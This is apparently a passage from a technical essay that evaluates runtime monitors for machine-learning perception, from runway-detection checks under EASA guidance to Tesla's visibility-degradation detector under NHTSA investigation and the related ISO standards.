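The network is YOLOv5-n, a small version of the YOLO object detector, with "runway" as its only class. Dario and colleagues trained it on synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. They defined an operational design domain (ODD) of clear daylight without fog or rain, one fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". The cone covers distances from 3 nautical miles down to about 150 metres, and it limits the approach angles and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Of the 12,212 available training images, 64% were inside the cone. The team kept only these, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images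 of five other runways for validation.

The three checks run in this order:

- The flight-condition check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. An aircraft would get these from instruments such as GPS, and in the test they came with the images. The images had no weather data, so the check covers only part of the ODD.
- The image check measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is among the most extreme values expected from the training images, such as the outermost 1%.
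- The internal check reads the logits of each runway box that the network draws. It rejects the image if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections during training.

The system uses a reading only if the image passes all three. The first two checks can reject an image before the network runs.

### Where an energy score would fit

Each monitor targets a different threat. An image can fall outside the ODD, it can fall within the ODD but look unlike the training images, or it can look ordinary and still lead the network to a wrong answer. Dario and colleagues classify energy scores as monitors for the third threat, although most papers call them out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors.

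An engineer can't tell from a high energy whether the runway looks unusual or the network has misread an ordinary one. The first problem calls for more varied training images, while the second may call for a better network. The Mahalanobis score and VOS have the same limitation.

### Results on ordinary landing images

The normal test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that weren't in the training set. A reading counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A drawn box matched the true box only if the overlap between them was at least 70%.

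As before, residual hazard is the number of wrong readings the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the number of correct readings it rejects, both as shares of all images. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Checks in use | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong readings rejected | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
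| Flight conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| Flight conditions and image | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 34% |
| Flight conditions and internal | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the checks roughly halve the residual hazard, but they reject 41% of all images, about three quarters of which the network had read correctly. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass, compared with 20.2% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have cut the residual hazard to 12.0%, so the three checks are only slightly better than chance on this test.

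The internal check rejects wrong readings more than twice as often as correct ones, while the other two monitors reject both at nearly the same rate.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the flight-condition check, which enforces the ODD and would not be triggered by an aircraft on a proper approach. But even if we exclude the images it rejects, the other two checks discard about 24% of the remaining correct readings.

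Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain, 9.7 percentage points, nearly matches the sum of their separate gains of 4.6, 4.1 and 4.0. Three independent monitors with the same individual results would together catch 51% of the errors, and these caught 48%. So the monitors don't duplicate one another much, but the same would be true of three alarms that went off at random.

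The image check rejected 19% of the test images. If it cut off 1% at both ends of all four measurements, it should reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. The new runways therefore probably look different from the 22 training runways, even though the same software produced all the images. Real camera footage would presumably differ more. The dataset, LARD, includes some real footage, but the team left it out because they had trained the network only on synthetic images.

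### Runways without a box

The internal check also has a gap that the averages hide. Every test image shows one runway. The network found 78.1% of them, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct, which works out at about 0.90 boxes per image. At least 10% of the images therefore had no box, and the internal check had no logits to read. These images would account for about half of the network's errors. (The estimate is approximate, because finding 78.1% of the runways implies errors on at least 21.9% of images, slightly more than the published 20.2%.)

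Rejecting every image without a box would catch these cases. If the aircraft is inside the ODD, a runway must be in view, so a missing box is always an error and the rule would discard no correct readings. Missing the runway is also less dangerous than drawing the box in the wrong place, because a missing box gives the landing system no false position to act on. The residual hazard, however, counts both errors equally.

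### Noise, blur and fog

For a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. They left the flight data unchanged, so the flight-condition check couldn't respond. These are some of the results:

| Corruption | Network wrong | Image check: residual hazard / availability cost | Internal check: residual hazard / availability cost |
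|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 4.3% / 57.2% | 21.5% / 8.5% |
| Defocus blur, severe | 61.6% | 0.0% / 38.4% | 48.6% / 15.4% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% / 13.4% | 32.6% / 10.8% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 15.3% / 31.1% | 19.2% / 7.6% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 1.2% / 66.6% | 21.3% / 9.0% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 0.0% / 67.9% | 28.0% / 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6% | 0.0% / 18.4% | 76.9% / 8.5% |

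Under mild Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each pixel, the image check removes all the residual hazard but rejects 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of the 68% on which the network is correct. Under severe noise it rejects every image, which is much easier to justify because the network is wrong on more than four in five. The check does not measure how the noise affects the network's accuracy.

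Dario and colleagues accept this as a precaution, since such corruptions are fairly rare. The case for rejecting foggy images is stronger, because the ODD excludes fog and the system should reject them even if the network can read them. The flight-condition check would have rejected them if it had weather data. Sensor noise is harder to judge, because a slightly noisy camera might be usable for an entire flight.

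The image check also misses medium frosted blur, which nearly doubles the network's error rate. It rejects 19% of the blurred images, the same share as without any blur. The blur probably changes the four measurements too little to push them outside their usual ranges.

The internal check performs worst under severe noise, where it leaves a residual hazard of 76.9%. Dario and colleagues point out that noise can disturb the monitor as well as the network, but that alone doesn't explain why the check rejected 46% of the correct readings and only 6% of the wrong ones.

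The noise must have changed the logits, or the check wouldn't have rejected so many correct boxes. It probably accepted the wrong readings because most of those images had no box. If so, the high residual hazard comes mainly from missing boxes, and the logits of the remaining boxes did give a warning.

### What carries over to energy scores

These results are a good reason not to rely on the network's outputs alone. An energy score computed for each box would have the same gap when the network draws no box. A separate check on the image can respond even when the network's outputs are misleading or absent.

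The results don't show that energy would fail as badly. The internal check tests whether logits fall within recorded ranges, whereas energy adds up their exponentials. If noise lowered all the logits, energy would rise, as it should. The problem of missing boxes also can't arise in an image classifier, which produces logits for every image. A detector could avoid it too if the monitor used the logits of candidate boxes before the detector discarded them.

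This network would be a poor test of energy in any case, because it has only one class. The sum in the energy formula then has a single term, so the energy is minus that class's logit. Ranking boxes by energy would largely repeat their ranking by the detector's confidence, and the detector already discards boxes with confidence below 0.695.

### What the European regulator asks for

In Europe, a company that wanted to put such a system in an aircraft would need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA sets out what it expects from systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Issue 02, from March 2024, is the latest finished version. Its objectives for monitoring ask the applicant to design a system that can:

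- check that its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution
- check that its outputs are within the specified performance limits
- indicate how confident it is in each output, and check that this confidence is high enough
- record the results of these checks

Dario and colleagues' first two checks match the two parts of the input objective. The flight-condition check covers range, and the image check covers distribution. An energy score could contribute to the confidence objective, but EASA wants the confidence indication to rest on actual measurements or on a quantified level of uncertainty. An energy of −9 is neither, so engineers would have to measure how often the network is right at each energy, and repeat this whenever they retrain it.

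None of these objectives sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. The applicant has to justify limits from the system's own safety assessment. EASA also says the concept paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance at this stage.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. The agency is also turning the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on that proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

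In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants, among other questions, how they will detect and manage data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A gate that checks one image at a time is not enough for this. For example, each image from a slowly ageing camera might pass the image check while the average brightness drifts away from the training data over several months. The recorded results would help engineers notice the trend.

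Monitoring during flight also doesn't replace evidence gathered beforehand. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that EASA's guidance requires applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, which they take to mean proving that no critical gaps remain within the defined conditions. A runtime detector might flag a type of runway missing from the training data, but the applicant should have found that gap before the aircraft flew.

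### Checking what the network has found

A network can be confident about an ordinary image even though it has based its answer on the wrong part of the scene. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try to detect this. They interpret EASA's guidance as also requiring a monitor for the network's "situation representation", the internal features that connect the image to the answer. They consider this the least developed of the monitoring tasks.

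Their network locates four points on the runway, from which a landing system could calculate the aircraft's position. An error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. On test images, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4, because some difficult images had much larger errors.

The network is a vision transformer that divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues approximate each description as a combination of at most eight patterns, which they call "atoms", from a learned dictionary of 512. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the colours or textures of a particular image source.

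The team sorted the atoms by how evenly they were active across images from a flight simulator and three satellite-based sources. The half with the most even activity became content, and the rest became style. For example, an atom active on about 10% of the patches from every source would count as content, while one active on 40% of the simulator patches and no others would count as style. About 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation fell on content atoms.

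That is encouraging, but it doesn't explain the network's performance. A version trained from scratch gave content atoms almost the same weight, 80%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

The runtime monitor checks which atoms are active in a summary of the patches that the network used. It estimates the probability that the image contains what the network needs:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + sum of the weights of the active atoms)))

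The starting value b can't be positive and the weights can't be negative, so the monitor rejects an image unless enough useful atoms are active. If b were −3 and each useful atom had a weight of 1.5, the probability would be 5% with no useful atoms active, 50% with two and 95% with four. A reviewer can see which atoms led to a decision, which is harder with an energy score.

The monitor needed only 34 of the 512 atoms to reach an AUROC of 96%, and 78% of those were content atoms. However, the test was fairly easy. The images to accept were crops that contained the runway, and those to reject were crops from the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is present, but not that it can find images in which the runway is visible and the network places its points badly.

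The monitor could be useful after a detector like the one Dario and colleagues tested. Valentin and colleagues assume that an earlier stage finds the runway and crops the image around it, and their monitor could catch a crop in the wrong place. A crop that cuts off part of the runway would be harder to catch, and they didn't test that case. They call their method out-of-model-scope detection, but Guérin and colleagues use that term more broadly, for every input the network gets wrong.

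Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that all four image sources might share a feature such as clear skies. An atom that responds to clear skies would then count as content, and the monitor might treat it as evidence of a runway.

### One layer in a safety case

Safety engineers don't expect any of these monitors to make a system safe by itself. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual approach, a safety case, which documents the arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers start from hazards to the whole aircraft, work out how each component could contribute to them, and give each component its own requirements. Independent testers then check whether the network meets its requirements.

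An OOD detector can support one step in such an argument by providing some evidence that the aircraft is still in conditions that the network's tests covered. The safety case also has to specify what happens after an alarm, including the immediate action and how engineers will investigate and fix the cause. Hodge and colleagues add that the system should log any violation that would invalidate the safety case, because the case has to remain true as long as the aircraft is in service.

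The argument is stronger if the layers fail independently. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the network from separate algorithms placed around it. Built-in detectors, such as the energy score, are efficient, but their performance depends on the network's.

On ordinary images, the internal check missed 80% of the network's errors. Under severe noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, so the same miss rate would have produced a residual hazard of about 65%. The actual residual hazard was 77%, because the check became less effective as the network made more mistakes. A safety case that multiplied the two failure rates measured on ordinary images would have underestimated the risk.

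Even independent layers don't help much if each one is weak. The image check catches 20% of errors on ordinary images but also rejects 19% of correct readings. Engineers would need 14 independent monitors like it to bring the residual hazard below 1%, and only about 5% of correct readings would pass all 14. Extra layers are worthwhile only if they reject wrong readings much more often than correct ones.

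Valentin and colleagues cite a target for large passenger aircraft of no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. A residual hazard of 10.5% per image can't be compared with this directly, because one wrong reading needn't cause an accident. The aircraft could compare readings over time or check them against other instruments. But those safeguards would have to provide nearly all the risk reduction needed to meet the target, and also substitute for the camera whenever the monitors reject its images.

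Rejected images would probably cluster within an approach, because neighbouring frames look so alike that an unusual runway might trigger the image check for much of the descent. Scattered rejections would matter less, since the aircraft could briefly rely on the last good reading. Dario and colleagues treated every image separately and didn't measure this clustering. They conclude that the availability their monitors achieve is still too low for a safety-critical system.

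## A visibility monitor on the road

The runway monitors checked stored images, and nobody had to react to their alarms. Tesla's degradation detection system runs in moving cars, where a driver may need to take over within seconds. It is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The detection system is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether it fails to do so.

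The system's method is not public, and nothing shows that it uses energy scores or outlier exposure. NHTSA's questions to Tesla mention training images and a classification threshold, which suggests a network trained on labelled examples of poor visibility. The case is relevant here because any monitor, whatever score it uses, has to warn early enough for someone to act.

Glare, fog and dust are covariate shifts, so an alarm for them would be a mistake under OpenOOD's definition. NHTSA, however, suspects a defect because the system didn't raise an alarm. The agency's definition of reduced visibility is closer to model scope. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, uses the term for light sources and airborne obscurants that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It excludes conditions the car can clear, such as rain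 the wipers can handle.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covers about 2.4 million vehicles and describes the problem broadly as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately.

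In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* calls a key step that could lead to a recall. The summary for this stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. It now described the suspected defect more narrowly, as a failure of the degradation detection system itself to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

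In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes with the same problem, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perhaps the same glare or dust made both the detector and its monitor fail, much as severe noise did on the runway images.

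The nine incidents can't give a miss rate because they came to NHTSA's attention through crashes, so they don't show how often the system warned a driver in time. They also don't show how often it raised a false alarm. NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help estimate a crash rate per mile, but not per mile driven in fog.

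### Tesla's updates and its case

Tesla developed the degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed in the cars. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars. NHTSA has concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

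Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare, according to the summary that closed the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The phrase presumably means that the network reads the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail that processing washes out, but not detail lost because the sensor was saturated. The claim also doesn't cover fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

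Photon counting would improve FSD's perception without necessarily improving the monitor. If the cameras work better in poor visibility, there are fewer dangerous moments for the monitor to detect. But if the monitor also uses the raw measurements, a threshold chosen for processed images may no longer suit it. The July letter includes questions about whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds because of photon counting, and which cars and software versions have it.

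Tesla's more general answer is that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays Reuters. This is reasonable, since an attentive driver can see fog without a warning. But the driver can't see the camera's picture. A sun visor may protect the driver's eyes while the sun blinds the camera, and someone whose car has handled mist before may take the lack of a warning to mean that the system is working now.

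According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA also asks Tesla to account for 15 public statements. In one, chief executive Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the investigation still appeared to be open in early December. The July letter refers only to an "alleged defect".

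### Where the seconds go

In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the delay to be split into intervals and reported for each kind of poor visibility and each level of severity. The first interval runs from when the obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it. Others run from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to alerting the driver, and from that alert to disengagement. For each crash, NHTSA also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

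The driver's response comes on top of the system's delay. A car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) travels 60 metres in two seconds. The times below are invented, and the last row assumes firm braking at 7 metres per second squared:

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Glare begins, monitor recognises it | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Monitor recognises glare, alert appears | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert appears, driver brakes | 2.0 s | 60 m |
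| Car brakes to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 7.8 s | 169 m |

Suppose a lorry is stationary 150 metres ahead when the glare begins, FSD can't detect the lorry, and the driver is looking elsewhere until the alert. The car travels 105 metres before the driver starts braking, and it hits the lorry at about 59 km/h. If the monitor had detected the glare immediately, the car would have stopped 11 metres short of the lorry.

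The car can also act before the driver does, and the letter includes a question about any braking or steering at or before disengagement. If the car in the example slowed gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment of recognition, it would be down to 25 metres per second when the driver braked hard, and would stop about 7 metres short of the lorry with the same monitor and driver. However, every false alarm would also slow the car, perhaps with traffic close behind.

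Fog thickens gradually, so it isn't always clear when to start timing. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances suggest a practical starting point, which is when the car can no longer detect an obstacle far enough away to stop. If FSD reacts in half a second and brakes as in the table, it needs 79 metres to stop from 108 km/h. If fog cuts its detection distance to 60 metres, it should slow to just over 90 km/h. A monitor that estimated this distance could lower the speed gradually, instead of either sounding an alarm or doing nothing.

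### Why AUROC can't reveal a late warning

Shuffling the frames of a drive, each with its score, doesn't change the AUROC, so AUROC contains no information about delay.

Two monitors might each flag 80 of the 100 frames in a ten-second clip of glare, filmed at ten frames a second. One misses the first 20 frames, while the other misses 20 scattered at random. If their scores are the same numbers in a different order, they have the same AUROC and the same 20% miss rate. But the first monitor always raises its alarm two seconds late, after the car has travelled 60 metres, while the second has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the first three frames.

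Real monitors probably behave more like the first, because the earliest frames of a fog bank look most like clear weather. A benchmark of fully developed fog hardly tests those frames. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row to reduce false alarms adds further delay.

NHTSA asks for the monitor's threshold and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". These counts would give the false-alarm and miss rates at the threshold used on the road, which is more useful than AUROC. If Tesla counted single frames, however, they would not measure delay. To measure it, engineers need recorded drives on which someone has marked when visibility became too poor. They could then report how many of these episodes produced an alert within, say, one second, along with the number of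 false alerts per hour.

### A quieter alert

A prompt alarm can still fail if the driver doesn't notice it. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks Tesla why it made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

There may have been a good reason for the quieter alert, since most alarms for a rare condition can be false and drivers learn to ignore a chime that is usually wrong. But a driver looking at a phone can hear a chime and can't see a yellow message. If the quieter alert added one second to the driver's response in the lorry example, the impact speed would rise from 59 km/h to about 95 km/h, and a test of the monitor alone would not show this change.

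The letter's questions about the detector concern the same trade-off. Tesla has to describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. It also has to describe any effect on missed detections, even where it only moved a threshold, and state how many fog, glare and dust examples its training, validation and test sets contain. A monitor trained on plenty of fog but hardly any dust could have good overall figures and still miss a dust cloud.

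### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

Two international standards for road vehicles deal with failures of this kind. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design can't cope with the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. A typical example is a camera that works as designed but is blinded by the sun. The standard calls circumstances such as low sun *triggering conditions*. Developers have to search for them, assess the harm they could cause, and improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable.

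A visibility monitor restricts use by limiting when the car relies on its cameras. Under ISO 21448, its developers would need evidence that it recognises the triggering conditions and that the driver can then take control in time. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as drivers trusting the system too much. The standard also calls for testing in scenarios that nobody has yet identified as hazardous, since a monitor tuned on fog and glare may be exposed to smoke or a mud-splashed lens.

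ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety needs, show that the data cover the inputs the component will meet, and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. For example, "warn the driver in time" might become "recognise glare within one second in 99% of episodes", and developers would need enough recorded episodes to test that claim. The same guidance also applies to the monitor if it is a trained network.

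Neither standard requires a particular detector, such as energy scores, or sets a maximum delay or miss rate. As with the aviation guidance, the manufacturer has to justify its own limits. NHTSA's letter cites neither standard, and its authority comes from US vehicle safety law, but in many of its questions NHTSA requests the kind of evidence the standards call for.

Both standards also expect manufacturers to keep learning from cars already on the road, which requires finding the relevant events. If Tesla can't reliably identify the crashes in which FSD was engaged, it will have even more trouble finding the near misses in which the monitor gave no warning and an attentive driver braked in time.
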